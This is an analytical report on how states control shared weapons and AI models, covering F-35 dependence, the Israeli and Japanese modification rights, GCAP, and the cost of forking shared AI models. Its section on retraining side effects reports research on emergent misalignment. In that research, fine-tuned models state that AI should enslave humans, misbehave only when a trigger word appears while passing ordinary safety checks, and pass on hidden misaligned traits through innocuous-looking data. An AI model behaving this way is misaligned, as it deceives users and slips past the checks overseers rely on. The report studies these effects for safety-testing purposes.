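The United States has little need for a secret device to disable the F-35, because it could stop sending software updates, close the laboratories in Florida, restrict access to ODIN or withhold spare parts. Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information* argues that contracts and export controls matter more than any such device. These measures work at different speeds. An old mission data file becomes dangerous when an enemy changes its radars, which may happen within weeks in a war. A shortage of parts grounds a fleet gradually,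 as mechanics take parts from some aircraft to repair others.

Iran's experience suggests that a fleet can deteriorate slowly after its supplier withdraws support. The United States stopped supporting Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some flying for more than forty years with parts that were smuggled, home-made or stripped from other aircraft. The F-35 depends far more on software and on a shared supply of parts, so it would probably deteriorate faster. Withholding support would still be a poor way to stop a surprise attack, but it would be a powerful threat in a long dispute.

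### "Jailbreaking" an F-35

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, was asked on a radio podcast what Europeans could do if the Americans withheld upgrades. He remarked that he should never say so, then said that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Jailbreaking a phone means using a security flaw to install software that its maker has not approved. Tuinman did not explain how this would work on a fighter. He also argued that the Americans needed parts made in Europe.

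A determined state might manage to load its own software onto the aircraft, since it physically possesses the computers. But it would have no reliable way to certify that software, and a fault in flight software can kill the pilot. The state would also almost certainly lose American parts and updates. A country with its own copy of an AI model's weights would be better off in this respect, because it could alter the model without needing spare parts from anyone.

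Tuinman's point about European parts is more convincing, at least for Britain. BAE Systems builds the rear fuselage and tail of every F-35, and replacing the company would take much longer than replacing most of the Turkish suppliers. But if both sides stopped deliveries, the Americans could keep flying a much larger fleet and would have more aircraft to strip for parts.

### Orders since 2025

Some governments have reconsidered the F-35. In March 2025 Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 aircraft, of which it had committed to only 16. The government had not announced a decision by the start of 2026. Also in March 2025, Portugal's defence minister said his country had to consider American policy when choosing its next fighter. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of the Typhoon and the Franco-German fighter programme, which collapsed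 ten months later. Switzerland decided to buy fewer than the 36 it had planned, but because of the price.

By contrast, most countries that already fly the F-35 or have ordered it in large numbers have stayed with it. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 of the version that uses ordinary runways and can carry American nuclear bombs. Belgium decided that summer to order 11 more aircraft. Denmark added 16 in October, although President Donald Trump had repeatedly said that the United States should take over Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom.

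These decisions do not show that the buyers trust Washington, because switching to another fighter is expensive for a country that has already trained its pilots and rebuilt its bases for the F-35. A country that has not yet received any aircraft can still choose fairly freely. But a European fighter would not always remove the dependence. The Swedish Gripen, the main alternative in Canada, has an American engine, so Sweden needs Washington's permission to export it.

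## Rights to modify won by bargaining: Israel's F-35I, Japan's F-2 and the GCAP fighter

Britain paid $2 billion towards the F-35's development and still depends on Lockheed to add British weapons. Israel was only a customer, yet it got its own electronic warfare and communications equipment installed in the aircraft. When American restrictions left Japan without some of the software for an earlier fighter, the F-2, Japan wrote it itself. Japan has since joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), whose partners agreed from the start that each should be free to modify the aircraft.

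### Israel's terms

Israel has put its own electronics and weapons into most of its American fighters, including the F-15 and F-16, and it wanted to do the same with the F-35. Its first agreement on the aircraft, signed in February 2003, let it comment on the design but kept it out of discussions about development, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Strategic Cooperation*. In 2009, the United States refused to share the source code, and the Pentagon opposed Israel's demand for its own electronic warfare suite.

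On 7 October 2010, Israel signed an agreement to buy 19 F-35s for $2.75 billion. Israel would be the first country to get the F-35 through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government sells weapons to another state (Lockheed Martin, 2010). By then Israel had secured American approval to install its own munitions and a pledge to adjust the electronic warfare suite to threats in the Middle East, according to Aviation Week's *Industrial Participation Helps Clinch Israeli F-35 Deal*. But the first aircraft would be almost identical to American ones, with only Israeli command and communication systems added. Israel put off the other changes to protect its budget and the delivery dates.

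The two sides took almost two more years to settle the electronic warfare terms. In July 2012 UPI's *U.S. OKs Israeli systems deal for F-35s* reported an agreement to install Israeli systems in all 19 jets. Aviation Week's *Israel, U.S. Agree To $450 Million In F-35 EW Work* added that the rules would change "somewhat" to let Israel make fast changes for its own region. UPI's sources expected the $450 million for the work to go to Israeli companies, while Aviation Week described a deal between Israel and Lockheed, so it is unclear who received what. The sum comes to almost $24 million per aircraft, or 16 per cent of the purchase price. If some of the money paid for design work that later orders could reuse, the figure per aircraft would be lower, since Israel had ordered 75 F-35s by 2024.

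Israel also does heavy maintenance on its F-35s at home, while most other users leave that work to the shared regional depots. In November 2020 it received an F-35 fitted with test instruments, which its air force uses to try out Israeli weapons and equipment.

These terms are unusually generous, but the public evidence does not support the conclusion that Israel has full control of its F-35s. Defense Industry Daily's *Adir Who?* described access to the source code as a "live issue" for Israel, and there is no public sign that Israel has since obtained any of it. In 2018 Lockheed won a $148 million contract for upgrades specific to Israel, including weapons certification and electronic warfare analysis, according to Janes. Israel would have had less reason to pay for this if it could change the main software itself. It also relies on the United States for engines, many spare parts and software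 updates.

### Software beside a closed core

Israel can add functions without the source code because one program can exchange data with another without altering it. The details of the Israeli version are secret, but the general method is common in modern aircraft.

The manufacturer defines an interface, a fixed list of messages that the core software will send and accept. An Israeli communications program could receive the aircraft's position and the targets its sensors have found, encrypt them and transmit them over an Israeli radio link. It could also send the core software targets reported by other Israeli aircraft, to be displayed to the pilot. The Israeli programmers need to know the format of each message, but not how the core software calculates a target's position.

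The national program runs on its own computer or in a partition, a section of a shared computer with its own memory and a fixed allowance of processor time. If the program crashes, it cannot overwrite the core's memory or slow down the flight controls. Engineers still have to test the new program and the messages it exchanges, but because of this separation they don't have to repeat most of the flight-control tests.

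The national program can only do what the interface allows. Adding a new missile, for example, would probably still require Lockheed to change the core software. New equipment also needs space, electricity, cooling and antennas, which are hard to fit into a stealth aircraft without making it easier to detect. Whoever controls the core can also change the interface in the next update, and the customer then has to adapt its own program. The supplier therefore gives up fairly little by giving the customer some of the functions it wants, because it keeps its secrets and its control of the core.

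### Why Israel got an exception

Japan chose the F-35 in December 2011, 14 months after Israel signed, and like Israel bought it through Foreign Military Sales. It planned to buy 42 aircraft, more than twice Israel's first order. Yet Domino Theory's *GCAP One Plane Three Countries* quotes Sadamasa Oue, a retired Japanese air force general, as saying, "We have no freedom to modify the F-35". So an early order does not explain Israel's terms, especially since Britain had committed earlier than either country.

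Technical skill does not explain these rights either. Israel needed a capable electronics industry to have anything to install, but Britain and Japan had one too.

Israel's combat experience was probably worth more to the United States. Israel often flies against Russian-made air defences, and in 2018 it became the first country to announce using the F-35 in combat. But in 2010 the Americans could only hope to learn from this, and Britain had been fighting beside them in Iraq and Afghanistan for years.

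Israel's political relationship with the United States is a better explanation. Since 2008 American law has required the government to ensure that arms sales to other Middle Eastern countries do not undermine Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. No such law protects Britain or Japan. Israel was also paying for the aircraft with American military aid, so it is very unlikely to have won its terms by offering more money.

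Israel also settled for far less than Britain had asked for in 2006. It got particular pieces of equipment connected to the aircraft, which the United States could allow without giving up the code. Three countries are too few to separate these causes properly, but the political relationship probably made the Americans willing to grant an exception, and the narrower request made it easier.

### Japan writes its own code

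In the 1980s Japan wanted to develop a fighter, the FS-X, which became the F-2. In 1985 its defence research institute announced that Japan could build everything except the engine, for about $1 billion. After long talks with the United States, Japan agreed in November 1988 to base the aircraft on the American F-16 instead. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that under the agreement Japan would pay for development and have the final say over the design, and American companies would get 40 per cent of the development work.

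Members of Congress feared that Japan would use American technology to build up its civil aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in February 1989, and Japan accepted stricter safeguards even though it had already signed the agreement. The US Air Force eventually released more than 90 per cent of the F-16 documents it reviewed, but withheld sensitive software and design data. Mitsubishi, the main Japanese contractor, kept asking for the withheld documents. In one round, the Air Force reconsidered about 250 of them and again refused to release about 200.

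Japan most needed the flight-control software, because the FS-X, like the Eurofighter, was designed to be unstable. The Americans said Japan could have the F-16's software only if the American manufacturer adapted it in the United States, with minimal Japanese participation, so Japan decided to write its own.

American officials considered this the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight. Japan had little experience with such software, although Mitsubishi had tested a computer-controlled version of its T-2 trainer in the 1980s. In October 1993 the US Air Force offered to test the Japanese software on its own aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly said they did not need help. The first prototype flew in October 1995, about two years late.

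By 1992 the estimated cost of development had risen from 165 billion yen to 280 billion. The withheld code probably explains only part of this, because the estimate rose well before the flight-control software was finished. Japan had also given the F-16 a composite wing 25 per cent larger and was developing a new radar. The Japanese cabinet approved production of 130 aircraft in 1995, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft*, but Japan built only 94. At 280 billion yen, development therefore cost about 3 billion yen per production aircraft, instead of 2.2 billion with 130.

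In return Japan got a fighter whose flight-control software it could change, because its own engineers had written it. The United States had withheld its code, which gave those engineers a reason to acquire the skill that Congress wanted to protect. In *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025), a study by the Italian institute IAI, Oue calls the F-2 "nearly indigenous" and writes that it enabled Japan to improve and repair the aircraft in service. GAO expected the programme to make Japan less dependent on American suppliers for its next military aircraft, and perhaps for civil ones too.

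Under the FS-X agreements, Japan still had to hand over, free of charge, any technology it had essentially derived from American data, while the United States had to pay for technology that Japan had developed independently. In December 1993 Japan asked for 12 more items to count as independently developed, and the Americans accepted four.

An F-35 customer could not easily copy this approach. Japan was redesigning the F-16 and running its own flight tests, so it had most of the data it needed to write and certify new software. A country that buys a finished fighter usually has much less of that data.

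### GCAP: freedom to modify from the start

Japan's experience with the F-2 and F-35 influenced its plans for its next fighter. In 2018 Lockheed offered an aircraft that combined the F-22's body with the F-35's electronics, but it did not guarantee that it would disclose the core F-35 technology, and the plan fell through. According to Oue, Japan wanted to be able to make repairs and updates on its own judgement. Richard Berthon, a British defence official, wrote in a Japanese newspaper in September 2020 that a partnership would allow both countries "the freedom of modifications we both need". Britain, Italy and Japan launched GCAP in 2022. Italy had also been frustrated by the F-35's "black boxes", components it could use but not inspect.

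Freedom of modification means that each partner should be able to adapt the aircraft to its own needs when, where and as fast as it chooses. In a December 2022 statement, the leaders of the three countries promised to support each country's sovereign capability to "design, deliver, and upgrade" combat aircraft, Janes reported. The treaty the countries signed a year later, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is less specific. Its preamble mentions "freedom of action", but the phrase "freedom of modification" does not appear in the treaty.

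| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Equal numbers of representatives from the three governments | Directs the programme |
| GCAP Agency | Mostly officials from the three countries, with a Japanese chief executive first | Places and manages contracts |
| Edgewing, the joint company | BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company, with a third each | Designs and develops the aircraft |
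| Subsystem companies | Rolls-Royce, IHI, Avio Aero, Mitsubishi Electric and others | Develop the engine, sensors and weapons |

A partner that wants a national change can ask the agency to place a contract for it, because the treaty allows contracts for the requirements of only one or two countries. The partner can also give the work to its own companies, but they would need detailed knowledge of the design. The treaty commits the partners to support transfers of everything the programme generates "to the maximum extent possible", subject to their laws and national security interests. If Britain withheld something on those grounds, for example, Italy could do little under the treaty except ask for consultations, because the treaty provides no court or arbitrator for disputes between governments. The partners may have agreed stronger terms in separate, unpublished arrangements.

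Black boxes are most likely to reappear in the engine, sensors and weapons. The companies that make these parts are outside the joint company and, according to the Marrone study, will probably work together in a more traditional way. Italian officials and companies want complete sharing among the three countries, partly so that each country can develop its own version if the partners later separate.

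In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, publicly accused Britain of not sharing GCAP technology fully with Italy and Japan. A new member might get even less access. According to the study, Saudi Arabia would probably be a junior partner if it joined, with limited information and little say in decisions. Germany could be offered similar terms.

Freedom to modify an aircraft also does not guarantee that anyone will pay for it. In July 2024 a British minister declined to promise that GCAP would survive a defence review, which worried the other partners. A year later the three defence ministers were aiming to finalise a major contract by the end of 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK Japan Italy set 2025 contract goal for new fighter jet*. They missed that target. *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) reported that British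 money arrived on the day the programme's cash flow was due to run out. News of a £4.6 billion development contract for the joint company followed two days later, on 3 July 2026 (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Shephard's *GCAP remains bright spot in UK rearmament efforts as international prospects widen* called the funding secure "for now".

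### Before and after signing

A state can usually bargain better for a right before it commits to a programme, while the supplier still has to weigh its reasons for refusing against the risk of losing the order. Afterwards the state has money in the programme, its air force is planning around the aircraft, and it would face costs if it left. Britain, for example, was still pressing for technology transfer three years after promising its $2 billion.

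Israel got approval for its munitions and a pledge on electronic warfare before it signed. It negotiated many of the details later, but Lockheed still had a reason to satisfy it because Israel had ordered only 19 aircraft and was expected to want more.

A buyer that makes its demands early still needs an alternative to the deal. Japan could have made the same demands before it bought the F-35, but its F-4 fighters were decades old and Congress had barred exports of the F-22, its first choice. Even an early agreement may not last. Congress reopened the FS-X terms within months of signing, before the Americans had handed over most of the data.

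The GCAP partners agreed on freedom to modify at the best time, before there was a design to argue over. But the source code and test results they agreed to give each other access to mostly do not exist yet. The treaty divides the programme into phases, so each government could make its payment for the next phase conditional on receiving the code and data from the last. A government that waits until the aircraft is finished may be as short of technical data as the US Air Force has been with the F-35.

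## Copying and changing a shared AI model: is it easier to fork than an aircraft?

A partner that leaves GCAP will need a factory before it can fly its own version of the aircraft, even if the partners share all their code and test data. An AI model is a file, so it looks much easier to fork, which means to copy it and develop it separately from the joint project.

To fork a weapon or a model, a state has to obtain a copy, change how the copy behaves, check the changed version, run it and keep it up to date. The table compares how hard these steps are for an aircraft and for a model whose weights the state already holds.

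| Cost | Aircraft | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a copy | A production line, and tens of millions of pounds for each aircraft | A fast connection and some disks |
| Changing its behaviour | Source code or new equipment, and usually years of work | Example answers and computing time, from hours to months |
| Checking the changed version | Expensive tests, but engineers know which ones they need | Cheap tests, but nobody has a complete list of them |
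| Running it | Crews, fuel and spare parts | Specialised chips, electricity and engineers |
| Keeping it up to date | Upgrades every few years | New training every few months |

Japan's F-2 is the nearest thing to a forked fighter, and it first flew almost seven years after Japan agreed to base it on the American F-16. The American search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, its altered version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025, about four weeks after the original came out. Japan changed far more of the original design than Perplexity did, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster it is to fork a model.

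### A file and a factory

R1 1776 consists of 671 billion weights of two bytes each, or about 1.34 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 18 minutes, and later copies cost no more than the first. Perplexity offers the weights to anyone, and the download page showed about 57,000 downloads in one month.

A state with complete drawings for a fighter still needs tools, materials, trained workers and hundreds of suppliers to build one, and it pays again for every aircraft.

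A partner can easily copy a shared model only if it has the weights. A government that sends questions to a computer centre abroad and receives answers does not have them. It could train another model to imitate the answers, which engineers call distillation, but it would need a model to start from and would get only an approximation of the original.

### Three ways to share access

The partners could each hold a full copy of the weights, or they could keep the only copy at one secured site where all of them can query it. A third option is to let each partner also retrain its own version at that site, without downloading it.

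The host can use an adapter to offer this third option without training and storing a second full set of weights. The host leaves the shared weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which its computers add to the weights whenever that partner uses the model. Suppose one block of weights is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million. A common method called LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 32 and one of 32 by 8,192. The host then trains and stores only about 524,000 numbers for that block, 0.8 per cent of the original. A partner could take its adapter home, but it would be useless without the shared weights.

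AI companies already sell this kind of access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers start from an early version of Amazon's model, mix in their own data and run the result on Amazon's computers. TechRadar's *AWS Nova Forge could be your company's cue* gives the price as $100,000 a year.

Governments want similar access. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a ChatGPT that is fluent in the Emirati dialect and may restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the United Arab Emirates hoped it would also follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's published rules would not allow all of this. Under *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a local version may differ in language or tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts, and must tell users when it omits something for legal reasons.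 OpenAI's bans on uses such as mass surveillance apply in every country.

The host can also withdraw the right to retrain. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that customers who had never retrained a model through its self-service platform could no longer start. Existing customers lose the option in stages, ending on 6 January 2027. Their retrained models will keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It is retiring the first version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. A government could negotiate a longer guarantee than an ordinary customer gets, but would still depend on the host to honour it.

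### What retraining costs

DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough cost calculation. The company first trained a base model, V3, then produced R1 from it, mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the computing time for the second stage, and *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure for the first. The table prices both at $2 per chip per hour.

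| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| V3, final training run | 2,788,000 | 5.58 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 (512 chips for 198 hours) | 101,000 | 0.20 |
| R1 itself (512 chips for 80 hours) | 41,000 | 0.08 |
| Preparing example answers | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| Whole second stage | 147,000 | 0.29 |

The second stage therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of DeepSeek's combined bill, and a partner that already had V3's weights could have repeated it for that amount. The figures for both stages leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at about a fiftieth of that of comparable models, so having a copy of a more expensive base model would have saved a partner even more.

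Since then, developers have spent a larger share of their computing on the later stages. In March 2026, the American company Cursor launched a programming model called Composer 2. It did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed this after the launch. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the base model had needed, compared with about a twentieth for DeepSeek.

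That makes Cursor's training very expensive compared with R1's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which implies about 17 × 10²⁴ for Cursor's part. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, Cursor's part would have cost very roughly $25 million.

Composer 2 is one programming product, and Robinson's remark was only approximate. Cursor's share included further training on large amounts of code as well as reinforcement learning. More systematic evidence suggests a smaller shift in the same direction. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed budget between the first training run and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one of 680 million. R1 is about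 a thousand times larger than the second model, so the trend may not continue in the same way.

| Example | Later training as a share of the total | What a holder of the base weights avoids paying |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 5% | 95% |
| Best division for a model of 680 million weights, 2026 | 28% | 72% |
| Composer 2, 2026 | about 75% | about 25% |

A copy of the base model is therefore a much smaller part of a finished product than it was in early 2025. This disadvantages only a partner that receives the base model alone. A partner that holds the finished model also has all the later training, and can change the model's values without repeating that training. Perplexity started from the finished R1 and retrained it on answers to 40,000 questions. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), they came to 80 million tokens, while DeepSeek had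 trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Making a model more capable has become expensive, but changing its answers on a few hundred topics probably has not. Partners who negotiate over copies should therefore specify which version of the weights each will get.

Running the model may well cost more than changing it. R1 1776 needs 1.34 terabytes of fast memory just to hold its weights, which takes at least 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a partner would need three servers. At $2 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost about $420,000 a year, more than DeepSeek spent on the second stage of R1's training. A large government would need more than three servers, and a population would need more still.

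### R1 1776: changing a model's politics

Chinese law requires AI developers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and DeepSeek's models avoid many subjects that the government considers sensitive. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity removed this behaviour from DeepSeek's R1 model. Human experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then built a program that recognised these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 questions. For each question, it prepared a factual answer with step-by-step reasoning like R1's own, and trained the model to give such answers.

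Perplexity tested the retrained model on about 1,000 questions, using both people and AI models as judges. The original R1 had censored about 85 per cent of its answers, and the retrained model censored none. Its scores on four tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics hardly changed. The largest reported drop was on a competition for high-school students, from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent.

Perplexity was testing its own product, but *R1dacted* (2025) supports its main claim. The study tested R1 1776 on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and found no censorship in its answers. But ensuring that a model knows the answers is much harder than training it to give them. One OpenAI model rated only 42 per cent of the answers as factually accurate, and another rated only 38 per cent. These percentages are uncertain because AI judges can also be wrong, especially about obscure events in China, but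 they give good reason to doubt Perplexity's description of the model as accurate and unbiased.

The operator of a model also influences what users see. *Relative Bias* (2025) asked several models 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. R1 was clearly more biased than the others when used through DeepSeek, but a copy running on Amazon's computers was not. This seems to conflict with Perplexity's 85 per cent, though the two tests used different questions and measures. The weights probably contained some of the censorship, and DeepSeek's own service added more. A partner that runs its own copy avoids whatever the host adds, even before retraining it.

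### National models, borrowed and home-grown

Several countries have built models for their own languages from the weights of foreign models. Bulgaria's INSAIT institute retrained Google's Gemma 2 to make BgGPT. AI Singapore has used weights from Google, Meta and Alibaba for versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

INSAIT used more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English text, less than 1 per cent of the 13 trillion that Google used for the largest Gemma 2. It reported strong results in Bulgarian without a loss in English. A model that trains only on new material can lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. INSAIT included English text partly to prevent this, and AWS also warns its customers about it.

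INSAIT built an earlier version of BgGPT on a model from the French company Mistral and later moved to one from Google. A developer that keeps its own text, example answers and tests can reuse them on a better base model, so it doesn't have to stay with the project it started from.

Switzerland instead had to pay to train an entire base model, which INSAIT did not. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens covering more than 1,000 languages, and its largest version has 70 billion weights. By the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token, training that version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

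In return they know exactly what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss consortium published its data and training code as well as the weights. Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A government that forks one of those models can change it but cannot find out everything the model learnt. The government can discover inherited behaviour only by testing for it, much as Perplexity had to search for topics that R1 would not discuss. A partner in a joint project could ask for the data and training code along with the weights. Having them would put it in nearly the same position as the Swiss.

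### When retraining changes something else

Partitions in an aircraft's software protect its flight controls from faults in a program that one country has added. A model has no such partitions, so training it on one subject changes weights that it also uses for other subjects.

The best-known demonstration is by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The retrained model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was retrained, it gave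 them about 50 per cent of the time. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Ordinary safety checks could easily miss this, because the retrained models still refused most openly harmful requests, and some versions misbehaved only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the question. Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o without being able to download it, so keeping the weights at one site does not prevent the problem.

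In their control experiments, training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The model apparently generalised from the intent behind the answers as well as their content. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) retrained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained on harmless answers to the same questions, and the resulting models showed almost no misalignment. Retraining is therefore not dangerous in itself, and a government that teaches a model its language or tax law has little reason to expect this kind of misalignment.

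A government that wants the model to write cyber weapons or to mislead foreign readers has more reason to worry. None of these experiments trained a model to follow a government's political line or a country's military rules. The data for such training might resemble the harmful datasets or the harmless ones, depending on how it presents the purpose of the answers.

Repairs can also look more successful than they are. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that retraining Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs. The steered model scored up to 79.4 per cent on a separate test of honesty, compared with 56.3 per cent for the original model, but it still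 gave misaligned answers 21 to 24 per cent of the time. A partner that tested only for honesty would have concluded that the steered model was better than the original.

Domingues and colleagues argue for broader tests for this reason. Their benchmark tests a model before and after retraining, using 3,202 items that cover eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They found that two models could have the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in quite different ways.

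A few servers can run such a benchmark in hours or days, since even ten answers to every item come to only about 32,000. Testing the F-35 took thousands of flights, but its engineers had a list of 65,000 test points and good reasons for each one. For a model, nobody can yet say which tests would be enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal signals before retraining could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. That might narrow the search, but changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learnt the narrow task equally well without the side effects.

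Forks of the same model could also pass faults to each other. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations and trained another model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too. The effect appeared mainly when both models had started from the same or closely matching weights, as the national versions of a joint model would. If one partner trained its version on text that another partner's version had written, it could pick up a fault that inspecting the text might not reveal.

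### How fast a fork ages

A partner that leaves stops receiving the joint project's new versions. Unlike Iran's F-14s, its copy of the model does not wear out, but it becomes outdated as other models improve.

If the partner does nothing further, it falls another day behind every day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December. When its developer published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

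The practical effect depends on how fast the joint project improves. One measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Mozilla, using data from the testing organisation METR, finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for the leading closed models. If the joint model improved at the same rate, after *t* months it could handle tasks 2^(*t*/5.5) times as long as those the abandoned copy could handle.

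| Months since the split | Joint model's task length, compared with the fork's |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 2.1 times |
| 12 | 4.5 times |
| 24 | 21 times |

If a fork could do 12-hour tasks when the partners split, a year later it would compete with a joint model that could do tasks of about 54 hours. Actual progress is less steady than the formula implies. On the index Raschka uses, the best public score rose by about 14 points between early June and early September 2026 and by about 31 points in the following three months.

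Ageing also matters more for some purposes than others. An assistant that helps citizens fill in forms can be a year old without much harm, but being a year behind is a serious weakness in a model that defends government networks against attackers with newer models.

The partner could keep training its copy. Developers of open models do something similar, though they also train new base models. Their lag behind the leading models suggests how closely a capable, well-funded group could keep up. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla puts it at about 4.4. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and cyber-defence. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers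 may tune their models to questions they can see. A joint government project might also progress more slowly than the leading companies, so a fork would fall behind it more slowly.

These lags also limit how long a partner benefits from leaving with a copy of the joint model. If that model is as good as the best closed model on the day the partner leaves, somebody will probably publish an equally good open model within three to ten months. After that, the partner would do better to abandon its fork and start again from the open model, provided companies keep publishing their weights. A partner that leaves a fighter programme has no such option, because nobody publishes the design of a modern fighter.

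Partners that stay in the project and keep national versions face a smaller but recurring problem. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable led Raschka's comparison within six months. If a joint project released new models that often, each partner would have to repeat its retraining and all its checks several times a year. It could reuse the same examples, but the side effects might differ in each model.

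### Is a model easier to fork?

If every partner holds a copy of the finished weights, a model is much easier to fork than an aircraft. At DeepSeek's prices, a partner could repeat all of R1's second stage and run one small installation for a year for about $0.7 million. Staff would cost extra, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much more expensive to train and run. But even Cursor's training, at roughly $25 million, comes to only about 0.5% of the £2.75 billion that Britain expected in 1988 to spend on developing a national fighter. The partner would have a working model immediately. The difficult part would be finding out what else its changes had done. The model's lead over freely available ones might also last less than a year.

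If the model's weights are kept at one secured site, a departing partner leaves without them and cannot fork the model, much as Turkey left the F-35 programme without its aircraft. It has to train a new model, as Switzerland did, or start from somebody else's open weights. Starting from open weights would put it only some months behind, a better position than that of a state that loses access to a fighter. The host country is an exception, because it could seize the computers and the weights on them.

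Partners that can retrain the model but not download it get a national variant rather than a fork. Within limits set by the host, they can change its language or specialist knowledge as cheaply as a partner with its own copy. They lose the altered model when they leave, or earlier if the host retires the version it is built on. If they store their training examples and the tests they wrote at home, they can keep both and use them to adapt an open model.

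## What the cases predict for states that share an AI

No group of governments has yet trained a leading AI model together, but researchers have published several plans for doing so. The plans differ on who would control the model's behaviour, and the two that cover enforcement in the most detail have no rules for a member that wants to leave.

### Plans for a joint AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes the most restrictive plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a computing threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. The largest version of Switzerland's Apertus took about six times as many, so it would have been illegal. Members would share benefits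 such as new medicines, but not necessarily the research behind them, and a member that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips. The paper discusses at length how to make the models safe, but it does not specify whose values they should follow or how members would vote, and it sets political feasibility aside.

A "CERN for AI" would be more like an ordinary European institution. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an AI equivalent would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise, but a board of national representatives would make the final decisions. Later members could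 join at a lower tier, to protect sensitive technology.

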